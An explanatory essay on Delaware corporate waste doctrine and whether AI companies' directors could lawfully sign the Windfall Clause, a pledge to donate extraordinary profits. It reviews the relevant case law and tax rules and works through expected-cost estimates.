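# Corporate waste doctrine and the Windfall Clause

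## What the Windfall Clause asks of a company and its directors

The Windfall Clause is a proposal that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) commit by contract, in advance, to donate a set share of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Signing is voluntary, and the obligation may never fall due. But many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law forbids directors to commit waste, which means giving away corporate assets for nothing. Whether signing the Clause would be waste matters in practice as well as in legal doctrine, because directors are unlikely to sign if they expect to lose a lawsuit over it.

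### Origin and purpose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed that an AI company might pay out its profits in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it with all of humanity. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any one company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

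Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, liked the suggestion but did nothing with it for some years. O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020) that doubts about directors' legal duties had held them back. He researched the legal question as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2018 and concluded that it was not "a particularly hard case".

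The full proposal followed two years later in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a schedule of payments, a legal defense and some sketches of how to spend the money. O'Keefe, the lead author, had by then joined OpenAI, which was an obvious candidate to sign and had helped to fund the report. OpenAI therefore had a stake in the report's conclusions, though readers can check the legal reasoning against the cases it relies on.

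The report's version is a contract between a company, called the signatory, and the body that receives the money, called the distributor. O’Keefe and colleagues leave the distributor's form open and sketch three possibilities: a panel of experts making grants to improve welfare worldwide, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals.

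The authors worry mainly that AI could do most of the work people now do while a few companies' stockholders collect most of the gains. Donated profits could support people who lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own, and could reach countries that own no part of the AI industry. The authors also expect some benefit before any money is donated, because people who know they will share in the gains have less reason to resist the change, and a binding promise is better evidence of a company's intentions than a published list of ethical principles. Still, they call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible", and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the Clause, all things considered.

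### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function sets how much a signatory owes for a year, based on its profits before income tax as a share of gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative version that works like a graduated income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits within its band.

In the worked example in "The Windfall Clause", a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The figure for the world economy comes from an OECD forecast. The profit figure was chosen for easy arithmetic, with no claim that it is likely.

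| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate owed on profits in the band | Profits in the band, in the example | Amount owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5 trillion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The signatory owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of its profits and more than all Americans gave to charity in 2018.

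Several design choices matter for the legal argument. The thresholds rise with the world economy, unlike Bostrom's fixed ceiling, so a profit counts as a windfall only if it is enormous for its time. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so the amount owed never jumps, and a signatory always keeps at least half of every extra dollar it earns (before tax). A jump would give it a reason to hold its profits just under a threshold, for instance by buying equipment it did not need.

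The 1% band requires little that is new, because a typical Fortune 500 company (one of the 500 largest in America by revenue) already gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings. The band gives both parties practice while the sums are small. It also creates a record of payments, which would make it harder for a signatory to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

In 2018 GWP was about $85.8 trillion, so the 0.1% line was roughly $86 billion and the 1% line, where *The Windfall Clause* places the start of a true windfall, was $858 billion. Only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was over the lower line, with profits of about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. On those figures it would have owed about $250 million, which conflicts with the report's statement elsewhere that no company has yet earned enough to owe anything. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about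 0.07% of GWP. Both profit figures are after tax, while the Function counts profits before tax, so both companies' percentages under the Function would be higher.

The lower threshold no longer separates oil companies from technology companies. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet have each since reported pre-tax profits of more than $100 billion in a year. The threshold has risen with GWP, which has passed $100 trillion, but profits on that scale still put a company at or above it. Crossing it costs a company little. In a $120 trillion economy, a signatory with $150 billion in profits would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the threshold, or $300 million. The 20% band would start at more than $1 trillion in annual profits, which no company has ever earned.

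Companies that make only AI are much further away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the cash flow of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Cash flow is not the same as pre-tax profit, but no plausible adjustment for the difference would close the gap.

### Adoption so far

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent is a fund that Anthropic announced that October, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the first contribution was 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion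 on November 23.

Anthropic's fund does resemble the Clause, since O'Keefe and colleagues considered variants in which a signatory would owe stock instead of cash. They thought a schedule based on a company's market value especially promising. But the Clause depends on an outside distributor that can enforce a contract. Anthropic wholly owns its fund, and the later contributions are at the board's discretion, so no outsider has a right to them. The company's seven cofounders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares. Canelakes noted that this pledge is revocable and not legally binding. It raises no question about corporate gifts, because the shares are the founders' personal property.

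OpenAI has taken different approaches. An earlier version of the company capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times their investment, an arrangement that O'Keefe and colleagues treated as related to the Clause. More recently, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that neither company had settled how its plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The law described below is for ordinary corporations, which the report considered.

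### Directors, their duties and the courts

An American corporation's internal affairs follow the law of the state that chartered it, wherever its offices are. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware because more major American corporations are chartered there than in any other state. Anthropic, for example, is based in San Francisco, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist court, hears disputes over directors' conduct. Its judges sit without juries, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

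Stockholders own shares in a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the executives and decides on the largest commitments. The board would decide whether to sign a contract to give away a fifth or a half of future profits.

Because directors make such decisions with property that is not theirs, they owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts usually find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own. A director who pressed for the Clause because the distributor had offered her a well-paid post would have a loyalty problem, even if she had studied the contract carefully.

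If a board breaches these duties, the injured party is the corporation, but the board controls the corporation's lawsuits and is reluctant to sue its own members. A stockholder can therefore bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually naming the directors as defendants. The stockholder must first either demand that the board bring the case itself or show that the directors could not consider such a demand impartially. Any damages go to the corporation, and the stockholder gains only as a part-owner. A stockholder challenging a Windfall Clause might ask the court to cancel the contract or to make the directors pay for the harm it had done.

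Delaware courts generally allow three years from the wrongful act to bring a claim of this kind. O'Keefe and colleagues point to *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, in which stockholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract that the company had entered into in 1986. The plaintiffs argued that each year's performance of the contract was a fresh wrong. The court disagreed, reasoning that any wrong had occurred when the company bound itself and that payments under a contract still in force were "legal obligations, not wrongs". By the same reasoning, a stockholder who objected to a Clause signed in 2027 would have until about 2030 to sue, when nobody would yet know whether the company would ever owe anything. A stockholder who waited for a windfall in 2060 would almost certainly be too late.

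The business judgment rule would favor the directors in that lawsuit. Courts presume that directors who had no personal interest in a decision, and who informed themselves before making it, acted in good faith for the corporation. A judge will not consider whether the decision was wise unless the stockholder overcomes that presumption, for instance with evidence of a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. The rule exists partly because directors who feared a lawsuit over every failed venture would avoid risks that stockholders generally want them to take.

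But courts defer to directors' business judgment only if a decision has some business purpose and does not amount to waste. Directors may risk the corporation's money on a product that fails, because the corporation at least had a chance of profit. The Clause looks different because the distributor supplies no goods, lends no money and does no work for the company. The people the distributor exists to help need not be customers, employees or stockholders, and under one of the report's sketches they are everyone alive. If the example for 2060 came true, the company would owe these strangers $488.12 billion in a single year under a contract that directors had signed decades earlier. A stockholder could fairly say that the board had given away the corporation's money.

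## What counts as waste, and which gifts are allowed

A corporation can give money away without committing waste. A Delaware statute expressly permits charitable donations, and large companies make them every year. Whether a stockholder could defeat a Windfall Clause in court therefore depends on how Delaware judges distinguish lawful gifts from wasteful ones, and on how hard they make it to prove waste.

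### Unequal exchanges and outright gifts

Delaware judges usually start from the definition of waste that Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery gave in *Lewis v. Vogelstein* (1997), a case about stock options that Mattel had granted to its directors. In a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Corporate Waste*, Allen described waste as an exchange in which the corporation receives so little that no reasonable person would trade on those terms. He added that most claims concern transfers that are in effect gifts, because they serve no corporate purpose or the corporation receives nothing in return.

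A company would commit waste by selling a $10 million warehouse for $10,000, because the exchange is so unequal. It would also commit waste by giving the warehouse to a stranger for no business reason. The Clause looks more like the gift than the sale, since the distributor pays nothing for the company's promise.

Judges defer heavily to directors when the corporation receives something in return. Under Allen's definition, a deal is not waste if the corporation receives any substantial consideration (something of value in exchange) and the directors believe in good faith that the deal is worthwhile. This is true even if a judge later concludes that the risk was unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this language in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early ruling in a long dispute over a severance payment at Disney.

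The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a waste claim in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). Disney had hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and fired him after fourteen months, which entitled him to about $130 million. Stockholders argued that the contract was wasteful because it gave Ovitz a reason to get himself fired. To win, they had to show an exchange "so one sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment" could think Disney had received enough in return. But the severance terms had a rational purpose, because Ovitz had been earning at least $20 million a year at his own agency and would not leave it without protection in case the new job went badly. The court considered only whether the contract was wasteful when the board agreed to it, because by the time Disney fired Ovitz it owed him the money.

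### From forbidden gifts to excessive pay

Waste grew out of a nineteenth-century rule that a corporation could do only what its charter allowed. Anything else was *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". A railroad chartered to run trains, for example, could not give its money away. Wells's *The Life (and Death?) of Corporate Waste* traces the modern doctrine to this ban on gifts, which courts adapted from the 1930s onward, chiefly in lawsuits over executives' pay. By then the rest of the ultra vires doctrine had lost most of its force, and companies had only recently been required to disclose what they paid their executives. Judges wanted another way to examine decisions that looked wrong but did not clearly breach a fiduciary duty.

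The leading case was *Rogers v. Hill*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1933. Stockholders of the American Tobacco Company had voted almost unanimously to pay six executives a tenth of all profits above the 1910 level. Profits grew, and by 1930 the president's bonus alone was $842,507. According to Murrey, in *Excessive Compensation in Publicly Held Corporations*, the Court thought the vote deserved great weight but could not settle the matter. If a bonus bore no relation to the value of the executive's work, part of it was a gift, and a majority of stockholders had no power to make that gift over the minority's objection.

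A majority may choose how to run the business because every stockholder shares in the result, but a majority that votes to give away the company's property also gives away the minority's share. Under the ultra vires rule, only unanimous consent could validate such a gift, and waste doctrine kept that requirement, according to Temple Law School's *Wasting Away*. A company with thousands of stockholders will never get unanimous consent, so a signatory could not make a wasteful Clause valid by putting it to a vote. A vote would still help the directors as evidence that the Clause is not wasteful, because stockholders are unlikely to approve a wasteful transaction, as the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned in *Singh v. Attenborough* (2016).

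*Wasting the Corporate Waste Doctrine* (Caywood, 2010) recounts that Delaware adopted the *Rogers* approach in 1952. But if an overpayment is partly a gift, so is nearly every bad bargain, and a judge who took the idea literally would have to reprice any deal that a stockholder disliked. Murrey reports that in 1941 a New York judge let American Tobacco's bonuses stand and called courts "ill-equipped to solve or even to grapple with these entangled economic problems". The modern definition of waste is severe enough to keep judges from having to reprice deals.

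### Where the business judgment rule stops

Since 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court has let a stockholder bring a derivative suit without first demanding that the board act only if specific facts suggest that at least half of the directors could not consider the claim impartially. A director might, for example, have profited from the challenged decision or face a substantial likelihood of liability for it.

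If the suit goes ahead and the stockholder overcomes the business judgment rule's presumption, the directors usually must prove that the transaction was fair to the corporation. If the presumption holds, the decision stands unless it was waste.

The rule's protection therefore ends at waste. Judges defer to directors because they assume that the directors exercised business judgment, even if badly. That assumption fails if no sensible businessperson could have agreed to the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court called the waste standard a corollary of the principle that a board's decision stands unless it has no rational business purpose, and put the burden of proof on the stockholder.

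Delaware judges increasingly treat waste as a form of bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. If a deal is so poor that no sensible person could defend it, the directors were probably not trying to serve the corporation. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Large companies' charters commonly include this protection. Kastler's *The Problem with Waste* points out that directors therefore cannot rely on it against a claim of waste.

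Wells objects that waste and bad faith are distinct, and that judges should hesitate before giving up the waste doctrine, which is a useful check on mismanagement. Waste concerns the terms of a deal, while bad faith concerns what the directors knew and intended. The difference could decide a case about the Clause. If a board sincerely but foolishly believed that a vast donation would benefit the company, a judge looking for bad faith would have to consider that sincerity, but a judge applying the waste doctrine could cancel the gift whatever the directors believed.

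### How often waste claims succeed

In *Steiner v. Meyerson* (1995), Allen doubted that anyone would ever prove waste against an honest and careful board. He compared such a case to the Loch Ness monster, very rare and "possibly non existent". Open Casebook ranks waste claims among the hardest for plaintiffs to win, but Wells writes that empirical studies disprove the common belief that such claims never succeed.

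These positions are compatible. Allen was speaking only of disinterested directors who had been neither dishonest nor negligent, and a claim can succeed in practice without a final judgment. A stockholder whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand internal documents and question the directors under oath. Caywood notes that stockholder suits reaching this stage settle more often than other civil cases.

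Two well-known waste claims that survived motions to dismiss were about pay. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim over the exit package of Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive. The bank had agreed to give him $68 million, along with an office, an assistant, and a car and driver for five years. In return he promised not to compete with the bank, disparage it or poach from it, and gave up any legal claims against it. The stockholders who sued blamed him for billions of dollars in losses. In *Feuer v. Redstone* (2018), the same court let a CBS stockholder challenge payments to Sumner Redstone, the company's controlling stockholder and longtime chairman, who was in his nineties and allegedly too ill to do any work.

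In both cases the money went to a powerful insider, and the stockholder could plausibly argue that the company got little or nothing for it. Under the Clause the money would go to strangers, so a judge would have less reason to suspect favoritism.

No Delaware ruling of 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the definition of waste. Delaware's legislature amended the corporation statute in March 2025. Morris Nichols' *Thirty Years Later* (2025), a Delaware law firm's memorandum on the bill, describes changes to the rules on conflicts of interest, the liability of controlling stockholders, and stockholders' access to corporate records. None of these changes redefines waste, but the limits on access could make waste harder to allege, because stockholders often rely on internal records for the specific facts a complaint needs.

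### Why charity is not automatically waste

Under the ultra vires rule, corporate donations to charity were often unlawful unless the company could show a direct benefit. *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1953, did much to change judges' attitudes. A.P. Smith, which made valves and fire hydrants, had given $1,500 to Princeton University, and some stockholders objected that its charter did not authorize the gift.

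The court upheld the gift. It reasoned that much of the country's wealth had passed from individuals to corporations, so corporations had to take over some of the giving that individuals once did. It also thought that universities help businesses by educating workers and sustaining free institutions. The judges noted that the sum was modest and that the directors had not given it to a pet charity for their own ends.

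New Jersey decisions do not bind Delaware judges, but Delaware reached a similar position by statute. Section 122(9) of its corporation law empowers every Delaware corporation to make "donations for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes" and sets no maximum. This removes the old objection that a corporation has no power to give. Directors must still use the power in the corporation's best interests, as O'Keefe and colleagues stress, so a board could not rely on section 122(9) to give away all of the company's money.

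Directors must also have no personal stake in the gift. O'Keefe and colleagues infer from other Delaware cases that an executive who steered corporate money to a charity that employed her would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts have not, however, treated a seat on a charity's board as a personal benefit, and despite the warning in *Barlow* they have let executives direct donations to their favorite causes. As of 2020, no American court had struck down a corporate gift in any of the few modern challenges.

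### The reasonableness test

Because section 122(9) sets no maximum, Delaware judges require a gift to be reasonable. The test comes from *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a dispute between Girard Henderson and his former wife. He controlled a company called Alexander Dawson, and she held 11,000 of its 40,500 common shares through a company of her own. According to Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, Henderson asked the board in 1967 to give stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation for a camp for underprivileged boys. The gift was about 2.8% of the company's $19.1 million income that year.

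Vice Chancellor Marvel upheld the gift. He read section 122(9) as authorizing any reasonable charitable gift and used the federal tax code's limit on corporate charitable deductions, then 5% of taxable income, as "a helpful guide" to what was reasonable.

Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Kahn v. Sullivan*, Justice Holland (1991) endorsed the test in a dispute over a much larger gift. Armand Hammer was the chief executive and chairman of Occidental Petroleum. He and his foundation owned an art collection worth $300 million to $400 million. After talks with the Los Angeles County Museum of Art collapsed, he proposed that Occidental build a museum for the collection next to its headquarters. The museum would carry Hammer's name. Occidental agreed to spend about $50 million on construction and $39 million on an annuity to fund the museum's early years, and to charge it no rent for thirty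 years.

Occidental's board left the decision to a committee of eight outside directors. A law firm gave them a 96-page memorandum on the proposal, but the firm also represented Hammer personally. The committee later hired independent lawyers and approved the gift again.

Several stockholders sued in 1989. One group soon agreed to a settlement that put Occidental's name on the building and limited the company's spending, but other stockholders objected that the terms were too weak. The Court of Chancery called the settlement's benefits "meager", and the judge said he might have voted against the museum if he had been on the committee. He approved the settlement anyway because he thought the underlying claims would probably fail, since the gift was within the range of reasonableness given Occidental's net worth, income and tax savings. The settling stockholders' own lawyer, who had won a landmark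 case against another company's directors, thought waste would be extremely difficult to prove against a charitable gift.

*Kahn* supports large gifts less strongly than its outcome suggests, because neither court held a trial on whether the museum gift was waste. The Court of Chancery had to decide only whether the settlement was fair given the claims' chances of success, and the Supreme Court reviewed that decision only for abuse of discretion.

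Neither court settled how large the gift was. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one side put it at 7% of Occidental's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The amounts in Holland's opinion allow a rough check. Construction and the annuity together come to $89 million, or 15.5% of Occidental's 1988 pre-tax earnings of $574 million. A further $10 million that the committee later approved for construction brings the figure to about 17%. These sums leave out the free rent but include a parking garage for Occidental's own use. If the higher estimate is right, but not if the lower one is, the courts tolerated a gift well above the tax guide, which by then was 10%.

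### The tax guide after 2025

Federal law still caps the deduction for charitable gifts at 10% of taxable income. A company may give away 12%, but it can deduct only 10% that year. Congress sets the ceiling as a matter of tax policy and doubled it from 5% in 1981, so it is only a rough measure of what stockholders should have to accept. A gift below the ceiling is probably safe if the directors have no personal stake in it. The upper bands of the Windfall Function could require a gift above the ceiling, and the cases offer little guidance on such gifts beyond *Kahn*.

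Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, a corporation can deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, starting with tax years that begin after 2025. A company with $1 billion in taxable income that gives $50 million can now deduct $40 million. At the 21% corporate tax rate, being unable to deduct the other $10 million raises its tax by $2.1 million. A company that gives 1% or less of its taxable income gets no deduction for that year.

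The floor should make little difference to the reasonableness test. Judges have used the tax code to decide when a gift is too large, and it would be perverse to call a gift unreasonable because it was too small to deduct. The change matters only slightly, because the Court of Chancery counted Occidental's tax savings in favor of its gift to the museum, and a company making the same gift today would save slightly less.

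## The cost of the promise, judged when it is signed

O’Keefe and colleagues accept that a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what Delaware courts allow. They reply that a court should value the promise as it stood on the day the board made it, when any payment was decades away and would probably never fall due. Their argument has four steps:

1. Courts judge a board's decision on what the directors knew when they made it, and ignore how it turned out.
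2. When a company signs the Clause, its expected present cost is very low. This is the cost if the promise falls due, multiplied by the chance that it does and discounted for the years until payment.
3. Signing could bring the company significant benefits.
4. Directors could therefore reasonably believe that the Clause serves the corporation, so the business judgment rule protects their decision.

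The authors rely on the business judgment rule and the reasonableness test for charitable gifts, and never apply the definition of waste to the Clause. Waste comes up only in an endnote on hindsight, which quotes *In re Tyson Foods*, a 2007 Court of Chancery decision. The omission matters little if the other steps of the argument hold, because a board that gives up something of small value for a plausible business reason has not committed waste. If the cost is high or the benefits are imaginary, the business judgment rule will not protect the directors.

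### Why hindsight does not count

In 2001 Tyson Foods hired Peterson, whose former company it had bought, as a consultant for up to twenty hours a month. The contract provided that if he died, Tyson would keep paying his wife for the rest of its ten-year term. After he died, stockholders complained that the company was paying for nothing. The court answered that even if the payments were waste, what mattered was "the cost of the risk placed on the company" when it signed. Tyson had in effect given Peterson life insurance, and an insurance contract isn't necessarily foolish because the insurer later has to pay out.

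Delaware courts took the same approach to Disney's severance payment to Michael Ovitz. The principle is well established, and a stockholder is unlikely to defeat the Clause by pointing to the size of a payment that nobody expected.

Valuing the Clause on the day it is signed makes the gift smaller, but it is still a gift, because the distributor need not give the company anything in return. In *Tyson*, by contrast, Peterson had given the company something, including a promise not to compete with it. The passage in *Tyson* was also an aside, because the court had already dismissed the claim as filed too late.

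The guide for the reasonableness test comes from the tax code, which counts a donation in the year the company pays it. A stockholder could argue that a judge who uses this guide should also count the gift when it is paid, rather than when the promise is signed. Neither of the leading Delaware cases on charitable gifts involved a promise that might never fall due. The Occidental museum gift included thirty years of free rent, which the courts considered at the outset as part of the whole gift, but that commitment was certain.

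Another part of *Tyson* shows that the directors' own knowledge counts. Stockholders alleged that a committee had granted executives stock options at the market price, knowing that the company would announce good news within days and that the price would then rise. Although the options gave the executives no immediate gain on paper, the court let the claim proceed because the directors appeared to have evaded the limits of a plan that stockholders had approved. The Clause involves no such plan, but a board with private forecasts of an approaching windfall could hardly defend the promise with an outsider's estimate that a windfall was remote.

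### How large the payments could be

If a judge did look at the payment itself, the tax guide would be 10% of taxable income. Under the illustrative Windfall Function, the payment passes that level at higher profits than the 20% and 50% rates suggest. A signatory with profits of 1% of GWP owes just 0.9% of them. The payment passes 10% of profits when profits are about 1.9% of GWP, or roughly $2.3 trillion in a $120 trillion economy, and reaches about 18% when they are 10% of GWP. Beyond that point the 50% rate applies to each further dollar, so the payment's share of profits rises toward half.

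In the paper's example, a company with $5 trillion in profits would pay $488.12 billion, or 9.8%. That is just inside the guide even with full hindsight, although a company that also gave away the usual 1% would go slightly over. The higher estimate of the Occidental gift puts it at 15% to 17% of income. If that is right, the courts have tolerated a share that a signatory would not reach until its profits were nearly 4% of GWP.

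Percentages may not reassure a judge, however. The precedents concern gifts of $528,000 and roughly $100 million. For larger windfalls, the payments would exceed any share of income that a Delaware court has approved, so the defense depends heavily on the promise's low cost when it is signed.

### What the promise costs at signing

To estimate that cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. The company would owe $488.12 billion a year forever if the windfall came, and nothing otherwise. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what it costs internet software companies to raise capital, and arrive at a cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars.

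The calculation contains a small error. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, so a dollar due in a year counts as 90 cents. The usual method divides by 1.1, which makes it about 91 cents. The difference compounds over four decades, and the usual method gives a cost of about $1.08 billion. The choice of discount rate matters more. Figures for the cost of capital normally include expected inflation, but these payments are in constant 2010 dollars, so a lower rate would be more consistent. At 8%, the cost is $2.8 billion.

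These corrections would matter little to a large company. The Windfall Clause report compares its estimate with the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which came to about $414 million in 2010 dollars. It finds the Clause about 60% more expensive, and the corrected estimate of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times Gilead's donations. But Gilead gave that money in a single year, while the estimate covers the Clause's cost for all future years. At a 10% return, a fund of $1.08 billion would yield about $108 million a year, far less than Gilead gave.

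The Clause might not appear in a signatory's accounts. In the comments on *FHI Report*, the post that announced the proposal, Ramiro wrote that accountants he had consulted would probably treat the $649 million as a remote contingent liability. International accounting rules do not require companies to disclose such liabilities. He added that investors tend to discount distant costs more steeply than the standard method does. O'Keefe replied that a court would probably ignore this tendency and discount at market rates.

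The result depends far more on the chance of a windfall and on its date:

| Chance of the windfall | Years until the first payment | Expected present cost at 10% (2010 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 41 | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 41 | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $207 billion |

If the first payment is 10 years away instead of 41, the cost is 19 times higher. The cost rises as the date approaches, even if nobody's forecast changes. A company that signed in 2027, with the same 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, would take on an expected cost of about $2.3 billion.

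### What happens as AI companies grow

The authors called a 1% chance optimistic in 2019. AI companies have since become much more valuable. If Anthropic's first contribution to its Public Benefit Fund was the 5% of its shares it had committed, investors valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Yet its cash flow that year was running at an annual rate of less than $8 billion.

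A valuation of that size does not mean investors expect a windfall. At a 10% discount rate, a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, would alone be worth about $2.1 trillion before tax, which is more than the whole company. The $207 billion figure is therefore higher than the market seems to support, at least for Anthropic. But a 1% chance of a windfall within ten years no longer looks too high for a leading company, and it implies a cost of $20.7 billion.

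The $20.7 billion is more than two and a half years of Anthropic's cash flow at the 2026 rate, far above a tenth of annual income, but only about 1.4% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. In the Occidental case, the Court of Chancery considered Occidental's net worth as well as its income, so directors could argue that a company's value is the fairer measure when most of its profits lie in the future.

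The company's expected profits also limit the cost of the promise. In the worked example, the Clause takes 9.8% of the profits from a windfall, so its expected cost cannot exceed 9.8% of the profits the company expects. Doubling the chance of a windfall doubles the expected cost, but it also doubles the stockholders' expected gain, so the promise is expensive only when the stockholders' prospects are excellent.

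That helps with the reasonableness test, but it does not support the claim that signing costs almost nothing. A board facing an expected cost of $20 billion would need to show good business reasons for accepting it. O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede this, writing that merely agreeing to the Clause would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". They add that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and conclude that the project is time-sensitive. They also suggest that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it has no clear prospect of a windfall, since its directors would otherwise be giving away too much.

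The estimate also counts only the payments. Investors might prefer a rival that has not signed, which would make it harder for the signatory to raise money. *FHI Report* calls this a valid concern and suggests that a signatory could owe stock instead of cash. Larks, a former equity analyst who commented on the report, replied that this would change little. A company that owes cash can sell new shares to raise it, and a company that owes shares can use cash to buy back other shares, so existing stockholders lose about as much either way. Larks also warned that a company might sign while the expected cost was low and later find that the Clause had made worthwhile investments unprofitable.

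O'Keefe and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to set lower rates for companies with better prospects. O'Keefe suggested another in reply to Larks. When it signs, the company could issue a special class of stock and place it in trust. The stock would carry a claim on profits so remote that it would be worth little at the time. This would also make the legal defense easier, because the company would complete its gift on the day of signing, and a judge could value it as of that day, like any other donation.

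### The analogy with stock options

Companies already make promises that cost little at first and may cost billions later. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. They let him buy 120 million shares at the market price of six cents each. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would be absurd as a year's pay at a small company. But the options were worth at most $7.2 million in 2005, because that was the value of the shares, and an option to buy shares cannot be worth more than the shares.

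The authors call options of this kind "incontrovertibly permissible", which is too strong. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), the Court of Chancery allowed a waste claim to proceed against insiders who had arranged to receive 200,000 shares for a total of $200. According to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds Waste Claim Valid*, a law firm's note on the case, the insiders knew the shares were worth more than $5 each. The transfer was visibly lopsided on the day it happened.

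The option award that Tesla granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018 is a harder test of the analogy. It was worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met every performance target. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024) reports that 73% of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother, favored the award. A stockholder sued anyway, alleging waste, breach of fiduciary duty and unjust enrichment.

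In 2019 the Delaware Court of Chancery called the size of Tesla's award to Elon Musk extraordinary, but it treated the choice of legal standard as what usually decides whether such a case survives. The stockholder alleged that Musk controlled Tesla, and a controller who receives money from the company is on both sides of the deal. The court therefore required the defendants to show that the award was fair. It dismissed the waste claim but let the claims for breach of duty and unjust enrichment proceed, according to Midpage's *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk*. Dechert's *Electricity in the Air* (2019) reports that even under the stricter standard, the stockholder had "just barely" alleged enough to suggest unfairness.

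After a trial, the Court of Chancery canceled the award in 2024. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) explains that cancellation was the wrong remedy because the court could not return both sides to their earlier positions. Musk had already done the work, and canceling the award would have left him "uncompensated for his time and efforts over a period of six years", as quoted in *In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action* (2025) by WLF, which had urged the reversal. The stockholder received $1 in nominal damages.

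The Supreme Court did not declare the award fair. Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* that the court left open many of the questions about who counts as a controlling stockholder. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that a conflict of interest, not the award's size, exposed it to close review, and that the waste claim failed at the first stage despite the enormous sum at stake.

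That helps a signatory whose directors have no ties to the distributor, but it should worry a founder who controls an AI company and wants the windfall to go to a foundation that pays him or his family. The Tesla case also leaves a gap in the analogy, because Musk and Zuckerberg received options in return for running their companies, while the distributor does not run the signatory.

### A lawsuit when the payment falls due

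Suppose that a company signs lawfully and the windfall arrives thirty years later. If paying would be an unreasonable gift at that point, the directors might have made a lawful promise that it was unlawful to keep. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote and think it cannot be right. They argue that directors must constantly make commitments on the basis of expected value, that some of these will turn out badly, and that the law should let the company honor a commitment if the original decision was sound. The Disney decision supports them, because the court treated Ovitz's severance as a debt once the contract was in force, and paying a debt is not a gift.

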